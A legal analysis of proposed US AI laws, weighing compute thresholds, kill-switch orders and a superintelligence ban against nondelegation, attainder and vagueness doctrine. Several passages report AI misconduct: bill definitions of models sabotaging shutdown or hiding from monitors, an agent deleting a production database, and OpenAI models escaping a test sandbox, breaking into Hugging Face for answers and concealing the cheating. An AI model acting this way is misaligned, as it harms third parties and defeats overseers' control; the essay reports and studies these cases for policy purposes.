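The harm done by a badly placed computing threshold depends on what happens to the companies that cross it. A developer whose harmless system enters the testing program loses some staff time and may face a delay. But it would be unreasonable to nationalize a company because its training run slightly exceeded the threshold. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to choose which companies to inspect, but a law that authorized takeovers would also need to require a finding about the system itself.

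### Who may move the line

Epoch estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold meant to cover only frontier models would have to rise 25-fold every two years.

Under S. 2938, the Secretary may "propose a new definition" by rule, but it "shall not go into effect" until Congress has received the rule and "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law." A joint resolution goes through both houses and then to the President, like a bill. In legal effect, Congress makes the change and the Secretary only drafts it. The bill therefore doesn't need to give the Secretary criteria for a new definition, and it gives none.

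This design protects developers from a Secretary who might lower the threshold to punish a company or raise it to excuse one, but it also makes updates slower. S. 2938 creates no fast track for the resolution, so a Senate minority could filibuster it or the leadership could decline to schedule a vote, leaving an outdated threshold in force.

California's law and the House discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan have much the same effect, because they leave updates to the legislature, with advice from an agency. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill differs mainly in giving Congress a finished rule to vote on.

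Letting an agency change the threshold alone would be fastest, but Congress would then have to decide the threshold's purpose. California's definition is meant to cover models "at the frontier," which requires raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Senator Bernie Sanders's sovereign wealth fund bill sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the Treasury must adjust every year, without a vote, "to maintain equivalency" as training becomes more efficient. If training became twice as efficient, half as many operations would achieve the same result, and the Treasury would lower the threshold to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

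These two purposes move the number in opposite directions. A statute that merely told an agency to "update the threshold as technology changes" would leave it to choose between them, and with them whether the law covers a handful of companies or hundreds. That is a policy choice of the kind Congress is supposed to make. Once Congress has made it, the agency's task looks like the "evolving" definition that the Court approved in *Consumers' Research*. (The AI Kill Switch Act draws its line by the cost of the computation, which changes for different reasons.)

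### The expandable definition of nuclear material

Congress faced a similar problem when it wrote the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946). The act defined "fissionable material" as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material that the new Atomic Energy Commission "determines to be capable of releasing substantial quantities of energy through nuclear chain reaction."

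The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, and private parties could not keep it without permission. The Commission could add a material to the list through a single finding, without asking Congress or the President. Ownership then passed to the government, and the former owner received just compensation.

Congress left much less open in that provision than the specimen clause does, although the two sound similar. Whether a material can sustain a chain reaction is a matter of physics that other scientists can check, and the statute fixed the consequences. The provision resembles the trade ban in *The Brig Aurora*, where Congress had already specified what would happen once Madison found a certain fact.

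When Congress rewrote the law in 1954, it made adding materials to the list harder. Under the version in the U.S. Code's *Special Nuclear Material*, the Commission must find that a material can release substantial atomic energy and that listing it is "in the interest of the common defense and security." The President must agree in writing. The decision then goes to the energy committees, and 30 days must pass while Congress is in session, unless the committees waive the waiting period.

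On its own, the security finding would be as much a matter of opinion as the President's judgment in the specimen. But the Commission must make both findings, so the security finding can exclude a material that meets the physical test but can't add one that fails it, such as sand. A drafter could use the same structure for AI by requiring a measured danger first and then a judgment about national security.

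The 30-day wait gives Congress time to object to an addition, but to stop it Congress would have to pass a law, probably over the objection of the President who had just approved it. A neighboring section, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), lets the two houses block certain nuclear exports by a resolution that does not go to the President. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) rules out this kind of veto, because Congress can change legal rights only by passing a law. S. 2938 avoids the problem by requiring a resolution "enacted into law."

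The nuclear definition has had little testing as a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited the power to add materials to it but has never done so, according to the NRC's *Special Nuclear Material*. Congress ended compulsory government ownership in 1964. This history shows that Congress once thought this much delegation sensible, but it doesn't show how a court would have treated an owner who objected.

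A computing threshold measures how much computation went into training a system, whereas the nuclear test measures the dangerous property itself. An agency that changes the computing threshold therefore has to rely on a theory about how training computation relates to danger.

### Half the shares by act of Congress

In the 1946 Act, Congress itself made the government the exclusive owner of nearly all facilities for producing fissionable material, instead of leaving that decision to the Commission. Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released in June 2026, would use the same method for AI companies. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in new stock, that would leave the Treasury with 50 percent of each company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the government, regardless of its charter.

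The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI businesses, which include data centers, chips and advanced robotics as well as models. In *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), Axios called that group of companies "massive." According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass under Republican control.

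On delegation, though, the transfer is much safer than the specimen. Congress has chosen the companies by formula and fixed both the share and the timing, so no official decides whether a takeover is necessary or which company to take, and the Treasury only does the calculations. Even Justice Thomas, who would let only Congress set the conditions for depriving people of property, could hardly object on that ground. The owners' stronger argument would be that Congress had called an uncompensated taking a tax.

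After the transfer, a seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and place its representatives on company boards. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commissioners would also have discretion over how to weigh these aims, because the bill does not rank them. If a developer could stay solvent only by releasing a risky model, they would have to choose between solvency and public safety. Hughes objected in 1935 that the Recovery Act's list of aims left the same kind of choice open.

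The commission would have a better answer than Roosevelt had, because it would mostly act as a shareholder, and with half the votes it could block a decision but not force one through alone. The bill also forbids it from coordinating competing companies' conduct, so it could not use its shares to write a code for the industry. Under the current test, a court would probably uphold these powers, but it might hesitate over the provision that lets the government's directors pursue the five goals even against the company's financial interests, since a private shareholder has no such privilege.

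## The AI Kill Switch Act: control triggered by an incident

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, but would not let the Secretary take possession of the company. It uses a computing threshold only to choose which companies it covers. Crossing the threshold would not be enough to allow an emergency order, which officials could give only after an AI system had misbehaved.

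In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### Which companies and which incidents

The bill applies to "covered technology," meaning any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud computing prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

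Because the threshold is set in dollars, a developer can use twice as much computing before reaching $100 million if the price halves. The bill lets the Secretary determine the prevailing price, but doesn't specify whether to use the price on the day of training or the current price.

The revenue test could also miss the newest systems. A model released in March, for example, had no revenue the year before. If "such technology" means that particular model, the Act would not cover its developer for it until the following January at the earliest. A court could avoid this by reading the phrase to mean all of a company's large AI systems, but Congress should fix the wording.

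Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
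- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

An event does not count if it happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing." (In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack or provoke a system to find its flaws.)

Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, and loss of control could include small failures. Lieu's August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), described an AI agent that had deleted a software company's production database on its own initiative. If a covered system did that, the Secretary could plausibly call it a loss of control.

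### Orders, review and fines

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred." The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident." The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary reports the order and the reasons for it to Congress.

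The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary can fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the Act, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A company that ignored a shutdown order for 30 days could owe $600 million. Few companies would take that risk to test a doubtful legal argument, so they would usually follow the Secretary's view until a court ruled.

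### A dangerous model is not yet an incident

Descriptions of the bill often make its trigger sound like a prediction of harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to shutting down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm." *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026) describes models that the government "deems too dangerous." *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes models that put human life or the economy at risk.

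Suppose federal testers find that a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but nobody has used it that way. Under the Act, the Secretary could not order a shutdown on that finding alone. The model has not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything, pursued its own goal or killed anyone, so there has been no covered incident.

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to events in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two new Anthropic models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that, according to Anthropic, the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The same gap applies here, because a safeguard that people can bypass is not a covered incident unless the model's conduct then meets one of the four definitions.

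The bill does mention future risk in its instructions for writing rules. The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take graduated measures when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Those rules would not let the Secretary order a company to use that ability before an incident occurred.

Lieu has also called a shutdown a "last resort," to be used only when nothing less will work, but the bill doesn't require this. After a grave incident, the Secretary could order a shutdown without trying lesser measures first, as long as it was proportionate.

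### The emergency power under each test

Unlike the specimen clause, this power depends on a defined event and limits the response to that event. A court applying the current test would almost certainly uphold it. The word "proportionate" sets a limit that a judge can enforce, much as "sufficient" did in the phone-fund case. If a system briefly hid one log file from its monitors and the Secretary shut down every product its developer sold, the developer could show that the response was far out of proportion to the incident. An order that stated the finding would also avoid the mistake Roosevelt made in his hot-oil order.

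The bill would have more difficulty under Justice Gorsuch's stricter test. He would probably let an official find whether a system killed ten people, but deciding what counts as a "high-stakes context," one of the bill's phrases for describing loss of control, is closer to a judgment. The consequence is also less definite than in *The Brig Aurora*, where Congress had fixed it in advance. The Secretary's order "may include" stopping a system or cutting off its users, which implies that it may include other measures. A court would probably limit those to similar measures, and it would be very reluctant to read "take action" as a power to replace a company's managers. Congress could remove the doubt by changing "may include" to "may consist only of."

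Justice Thomas might accept the provision because Congress wrote the conditions under which a company can lose the use of its system. He would have more trouble with the loss-of-control category because it is vague, so the Secretary would decide much of what it covers.

The bill also does not limit how old an incident can be or how long an order can last. An incident from three years ago still counts as one that "has occurred" even if the developer fixed the cause the next day, although an order based on it could hardly be proportionate to the incident's "immediacy." Neither omission is likely to make the delegation invalid, but a company could spend months arguing that an order that was proportionate in May is excessive by September.

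### The power to rewrite the coverage definition

The bill's second delegation is much looser. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary "shall update by rule" the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology," so the $100 million and $500 million figures might last only three months.

The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies that could advance AI capabilities in national security, what the systems can do, how developers release them, and "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant."

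These factors can support opposite decisions. A Secretary concerned about small businesses could raise the revenue threshold, while one concerned about biological weapons could abolish it and cover a startup with 20 employees. Both could truthfully claim to have considered every factor, and no one could tell from the bill which had followed Congress's policy. Justice Roberts made a similar complaint about the conflicting purposes of wartime price control.

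The rules for what an AI law covers need updating, as LawAI, a legal research organization, argued in comments on a California policy report. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill leaves the updates to Congress, while the Kill Switch Act assigns them to the Secretary.

Under the current test, the government would probably win on this power too. It could argue that "update" allows only modest changes, since the Supreme Court read "modify" that way in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the student-loan case. A court could also read "other factors" to mean factors like those listed. At first, a newly covered company would have to do little more than maintain an off switch and report incidents. But coverage also exposes it to emergency orders and fines of $20 million a day, and *Whitman* requires more guidance for greater powers. The developer's case is stronger here than against the emergency power.

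The provision would probably fail the stricter tests. It would let an official decide who had to obey the law, which was Gorsuch's objection in *Gundy*. Justice Kagan's reasoning for upholding the registration law in that case would not save the provision, because the Kill Switch Act contains no instruction like the one she found in the registration law. In Thomas's view, deciding who must obey rules backed by fines this large is part of the core legislative power.

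Congress could keep the annual update and make it legally safer by deleting the open-ended factor and letting the Secretary add a system only if it could cause harm on the scale the bill already uses, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. If a court struck down the update power alone, the rest of the bill could probably survive. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act, which has a clause preserving its other provisions when a court strikes one down. The original dollar figures would then stay in effect until Congress changed them.

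### Would the July 2026 incident count?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally when the models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release.

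The sponsors cite this incident as a reason for the bill, but the bill's testing exclusion predates the incident's disclosure. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the law would not cover the episode at all because it was "contained within a deliberate evaluation." TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) says only that the episode may not qualify.

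The Secretary could argue that the red-teaming exclusion stopped applying once the models left their test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place "in a controlled environment" and simulates real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were not a simulation, and OpenAI did not control them. This reading also fits the exclusion's purpose, which is to let a developer provoke bad behavior safely without having to report every result. A break-in at another company does not serve that purpose.

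OpenAI's best reply would rely on the words "or other structured testing." The bill treats red-teaming as one type of structured testing, done in a controlled environment. "Other" structured testing may therefore happen somewhere less controlled, and OpenAI's evaluation was still running when the models got out. This textual argument is strong, but the Secretary's reading fits the bill as a whole better, and a judge could accept either.

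Even without the exclusion, the Secretary would have to fit the incident into one of the four categories. Hugging Face initially found that some internal datasets and credentials had been accessed, according to TechRepublic, which probably falls far short of $100 million in damage. Loss of control fits best, but OpenAI could argue that its models were pursuing the goal it had given them, solving the test, by a method it had not intended. The Secretary could answer that breaking into Hugging Face had become a separate goal, or that the models had bypassed safety restrictions without permission, which the bill lists as an example of loss of control.

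An incident involving a large, unreleased prototype could count under the Act if OpenAI qualified as a covered company because of its commercial models. The Act's definition of a covered company requires offering systems to third parties, but its definition of "covered technology" depends only on the cost of computing. Broadband Breakfast applies the third-party requirement to the systems themselves, which makes the prototype's unreleased status seem a bigger obstacle than it is.

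Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models got into other organizations' systems during testing, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. If a court read "structured testing" broadly, the exclusion would prevent the Secretary from issuing an emergency order in response to any of these break-ins.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exception. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, the act excuses a model's deception of its developer during a test designed to elicit deception, and its loss-of-control trigger requires no showing of harm. Lieu and Moran could likewise exclude only behavior that a test was meant to provoke and that stayed inside the test environment.

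### Who decides what "structured testing" means

The Secretary would decide first, and if the company sued, the D.C. Circuit would decide. Before 2024, that court would probably have accepted the Secretary's reading of an unclear phrase if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, but they may not defer to it merely because the statute is ambiguous.

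The D.C. Circuit would therefore decide for itself whether a test continues after a model escapes. It would still defer somewhat to the Secretary on the facts, such as when the models got out and what they did next, because *Loper Bright* preserved deferential review of an agency's factual findings.

Roberts also recognized that Congress sometimes expressly gives an agency the power to define a term. A court then has to determine the limits of that power and check that the agency has acted reasonably within them. The Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary this power over "covered entity" and "covered technology," but not over "covered incident." (Roll Call reported that officials would also determine which incidents the bill covers, which the text does not provide.)

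So *Loper Bright* helps the government defend the emergency power against a delegation challenge, because the Secretary cannot expand the trigger by reinterpreting it. It helps much less with the power to rewrite the coverage definition, because a court would have to respect any choice Congress had left to the Secretary, unless the Constitution barred Congress from delegating that choice.

### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

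The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government act before an incident, but it would have to go to court first. The Commerce Department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc reported that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

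The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Judges usually weigh both kinds of harm before granting such an order, but some might not if the law lists only one.

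This draft would be very hard to challenge as an unconstitutional delegation of power. Congress would have set the scale of harm, its causes and how close the danger must be, and an official could only file a case. The standard resembles the "imminent hazard" in *Touby*, where the Attorney General could act without asking a judge first. The Constitution would also allow Congress to let an official act before going to court, since in *Fahey* the Supreme Court let bank supervisors seize a company before any hearing.

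Anthropic has its own reasons for preferring a judge. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company protecting itself after an erratic administration targeted it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who described the text as a translation of the company's published proposals that did not include everything the company wanted in law.

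The Secretary of Homeland Security could not use the Kill Switch Act against the nerve-agent model until an incident happened, but under Anthropic's draft Commerce could go to court if it could prove that an attack was imminent. Neither bill clearly covers the July incident. The Kill Switch Act might exclude it as testing, and under Anthropic's draft the government would struggle to show that a break-in Hugging Face had already contained posed an imminent billion-dollar risk.

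Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary order a pause immediately but having the order lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended it. Officials could still act as fast as the Kill Switch Act allows.

### A law that fits only a few companies

A Reed Smith lawyer said in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach the $500 million revenue threshold. One of them might argue that Congress had aimed the law at it, violating the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. The D.C. Circuit has assumed, without deciding, that the ban protects corporations.

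The argument would almost certainly fail against this bill. Its definition describes a class that companies can enter or leave as their revenue changes, and maintaining an off switch is not a punishment. A company can be fined only after it has broken the law and had a chance for a hearing.

Congress can sometimes name its target. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave the government custody of former President Richard Nixon's papers, because Congress had good reason to treat him as "a legitimate class of one" and was not punishing him. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected an attainder challenge to a law that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The court thought the law was meant to protect national security.

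A company has a better case when legislators blame it for something and make it pay. After an accident shut down a nuclear plant in New York, the state legislature declared that the owner, Consolidated Edison, had failed to take reasonable care, and barred it from passing the cost of the shutdown on to customers. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2002 as a bill of attainder.

Congress must be specific to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, but it risks violating the attainder ban if it singles out a company for punishment. It can safely describe the dangerous event, the permitted response and the size of the companies covered. A law declaring OpenAI reckless for the July incident and confiscating its data centers would leave the President almost nothing to decide, so a delegation challenge would fail, but an attainder challenge would have a good chance of succeeding.

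## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: control triggered by what a system can do

A capability threshold is a legal line based on what a system can do, so officials can act before it hurts anyone. Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, built the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) around one and introduced the bill on September 23, 2026. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the current Republican Congress. After the November elections, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the bill as gaining support, though moderate Democrats had not committed themselves.

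### The ban, the pause and the charter

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, a much larger category. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's official summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of capacity would reach the Sanders bill's threshold in under three days.

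The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins reports that labs would also have to give the department's Secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers.

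Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government would force companies that broke the law to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Wilkins adds that the bill could bar employees from the industry for 10 years. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

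When the pause ends depends partly on the people who run the government. A President could prolong it by leaving senior posts in the department empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving very thin rules. In the *Aurora* case, by contrast, the revival of the trade ban depended on what foreign governments did or failed to do. The President's influence over the length of the pause probably wouldn't lead a court to strike it down, since Congress would have imposed the pause directly, but a fixed end date would remove the problem.

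A more serious delegation problem is who controls the lower threshold. Wilkins reports that the Secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology advances. That is consistent with the 10<sup>25</sup> figure if the figure is only a starting point. The Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power, but a company that breaks that law pays a fine. Under this bill, a Secretary who lowered the threshold could turn a researcher's lawful work into a crime. If Congress did not tell the Secretary what purpose the threshold serves, this would be the easiest part of the bill to challenge.

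### "Match" or "exceed"

One of the two definitions of superintelligence in the sponsors' early summary covers a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Reports on the introduced bill describe a stricter definition. Stan writes that the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and ABC News reports that it must exceed human cognitive ability.

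The choice between "match" and "exceed" could decide whether products already on sale are legal. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would only equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that "match" people would also cover AGI, so if a company had advertised a model as AGI, prosecutors could quote the advertisement against it in court. The advertisement would be much weaker evidence under a ban on systems that "exceed" people.

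The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The early summary gives "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as examples. Nobody can safely test that ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from lesser skills, such as hacking or persuasion. The word "undermining" also makes the definition very broad, since a model that could only write effective propaganda might qualify.

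The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that display these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign.

If the list is a ban, it may cover models that already exist. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* says today's leading models can already write and refine their own software. A prosecutor could call the first behavior deception and the second self-modification. To avoid banning a model that bluffs at poker, for instance, Congress would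 need to specify that deception means misleading the people responsible for monitoring or shutting down the system.

### What a court would have to measure

Suppose the department ordered OpenAI to destroy a model on the ground that it was superintelligent, and OpenAI sued. Judges routinely decide technical disputes with the help of expert witnesses, but these experts would first need to know which people to compare the model with. Scientific American compares superintelligence with the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The bill's phrase "human cognitive performance" could also mean that of an average adult or a typical professional. If an average adult scores 40 on a test, the best specialist scores 90 and the model scores 70, the model exceeds human performance when compared with the average adult but not when compared with the best specialist.

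They would also need a way to count tasks. Imagine a test with 20 tasks, of which 14 take a skilled person one hour each and six take 10 hours each. A model that beats people at all the short tasks and none of the long ones outperforms them on 70 percent of the tasks, but those tasks make up only 14 of the 74 hours of work, or 19 percent. The model therefore outperforms people at "most" tasks if each task counts equally but not if tasks are weighted by working time, and the word "most" doesn't specify which measure to use.

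The evidence from late 2026 has the same problem. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization.

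Three days earlier, Epoch AI had published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the key findings. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, which would count as matching a human but not exceeding one.

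Epoch's figures also show that a model can cross a threshold on one test and stay below it on another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on the hand-graded work and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A legal limit of 75 percent on the hand-graded work would stop Fable and allow Astra, while a limit on the benchmark index would probably stop both or neither.

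METR and Epoch measured different kinds of work, so their results don't contradict each other. But OpenAI's lawyers could cite Epoch and the government's could cite METR, and both would be relying on competent research. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that neither excellent results on one type of task nor failures on seemingly obvious tasks can show whether a system has broad ability. If that is right, a judge can't settle the question by counting a system's successes and failures.

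A court could still apply "match or exceed" in easy cases. Under any reading, the phrase would cover a system that did every intellectual job better than the best specialist and exclude a spam filter. Developers and the government would litigate about the leading models of late 2026, which fall between those extremes.

### The dispute over perplexity

A single number summarizing a model's general ability would make a judge's job much easier. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring this by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

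Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to each token), and the evaluator looks at the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For a text of N words with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>:

perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to four successive words, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

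Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

The last objection matters most for a legal limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If the law prohibited any model with a perplexity below 5, a developer could stop at 5.2 with a model that completes 30 percent of a set of engineering tasks, then use reinforcement learning to raise that to 70 percent. The model would remain legal as long as its perplexity stayed at 5.2. The developer could also make the model's predictions slightly less confident, which would raise its perplexity without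 making it much less useful.

Human performance also doesn't provide a natural threshold for perplexity. Shlegeris, Roger, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people predicted the next token worse than even fairly small language models of the time. A law that banned systems better than people at predicting text would have banned models that nobody considers superintelligent. Congress would have to choose a perplexity score far better than human performance and explain why systems become dangerous at that point.

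Perplexity would, however, be a clear standard for delegating authority. If the statute named the texts and the method of calculation, two experts would get nearly the same answer, and a judge could easily tell whether an official had obeyed the law. Like the computing threshold, perplexity could satisfy the Constitution even if it predicted danger poorly.

### Touby and the power to create crimes

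Drug law is a precedent for letting officials add to a list of dangerous things, with prison for people who ignore the list. By the 1980s, chemists were making "designer drugs," which differed slightly from banned drugs chemically but had similar effects. Adding a drug to the controlled list usually took six to 12 months, and by then the chemists could have switched to a new one. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General add drugs temporarily through a faster process.

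The Drug Enforcement Administration, acting for the Attorney General, used this power in 1987 against a stimulant called Euphoria. Federal agents later found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, and a court convicted the couple of making the drug. The Toubys argued that Congress had unlawfully let the Attorney General define a crime.

In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Attorney General's power to temporarily list drugs as controlled substances. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed to the limits in the statute. The Attorney General had to weigh the evidence of abuse, find an "imminent hazard," publish a notice 30 days in advance, and consider comments from the Secretary of Health and Human Services. A temporary listing lasted one year and could be extended by six months.

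The Toubys argued that Congress must give more than an intelligible principle when an official's decision can send people to prison. O'Connor acknowledged that the Court's cases were unclear on this point, but she did not resolve it because the drug law was specific enough even under a stricter rule. The Court has still not answered the question. *Gundy* also involved a crime, but Justice Kagan's opinion applied the ordinary intelligible-principle test.

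The open question matters for the Sanders and Casar bill because the bill carries 20-year sentences. A cautious drafter would assume that the stricter rule applies and give the Secretary of AI at least as much guidance as the Attorney General had. Under that approach, the Secretary could lower the computing threshold only after finding a stated danger, considering listed evidence and giving notice, and the change would lapse unless the Secretary completed a fuller process. The bill would lack these safeguards if it let the Secretary define "advanced" without limits.

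The parallel with drugs is imperfect. Doctors and police can report what a drug has already done to the people who took it. An AI regulator would often have only test results for a system that nobody outside the company had used, and would have to predict what people might do with it.

### Vagueness is a separate objection

A person facing prison could also argue that the law is too vague. Under the Due Process Clause, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and be clear enough to keep police and prosecutors from enforcing it arbitrarily. This vagueness doctrine is separate from the nondelegation doctrine, which concerns whether Congress made the important choices.

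If the Secretary set the bill's threshold for advanced AI at 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, every developer would know what the law required. The rule would not be vague, but it would be open to the objection that the Secretary had made a choice that belonged to Congress. Congress itself would impose the ban on superintelligence, but a developer might not be able to tell which systems it covered.

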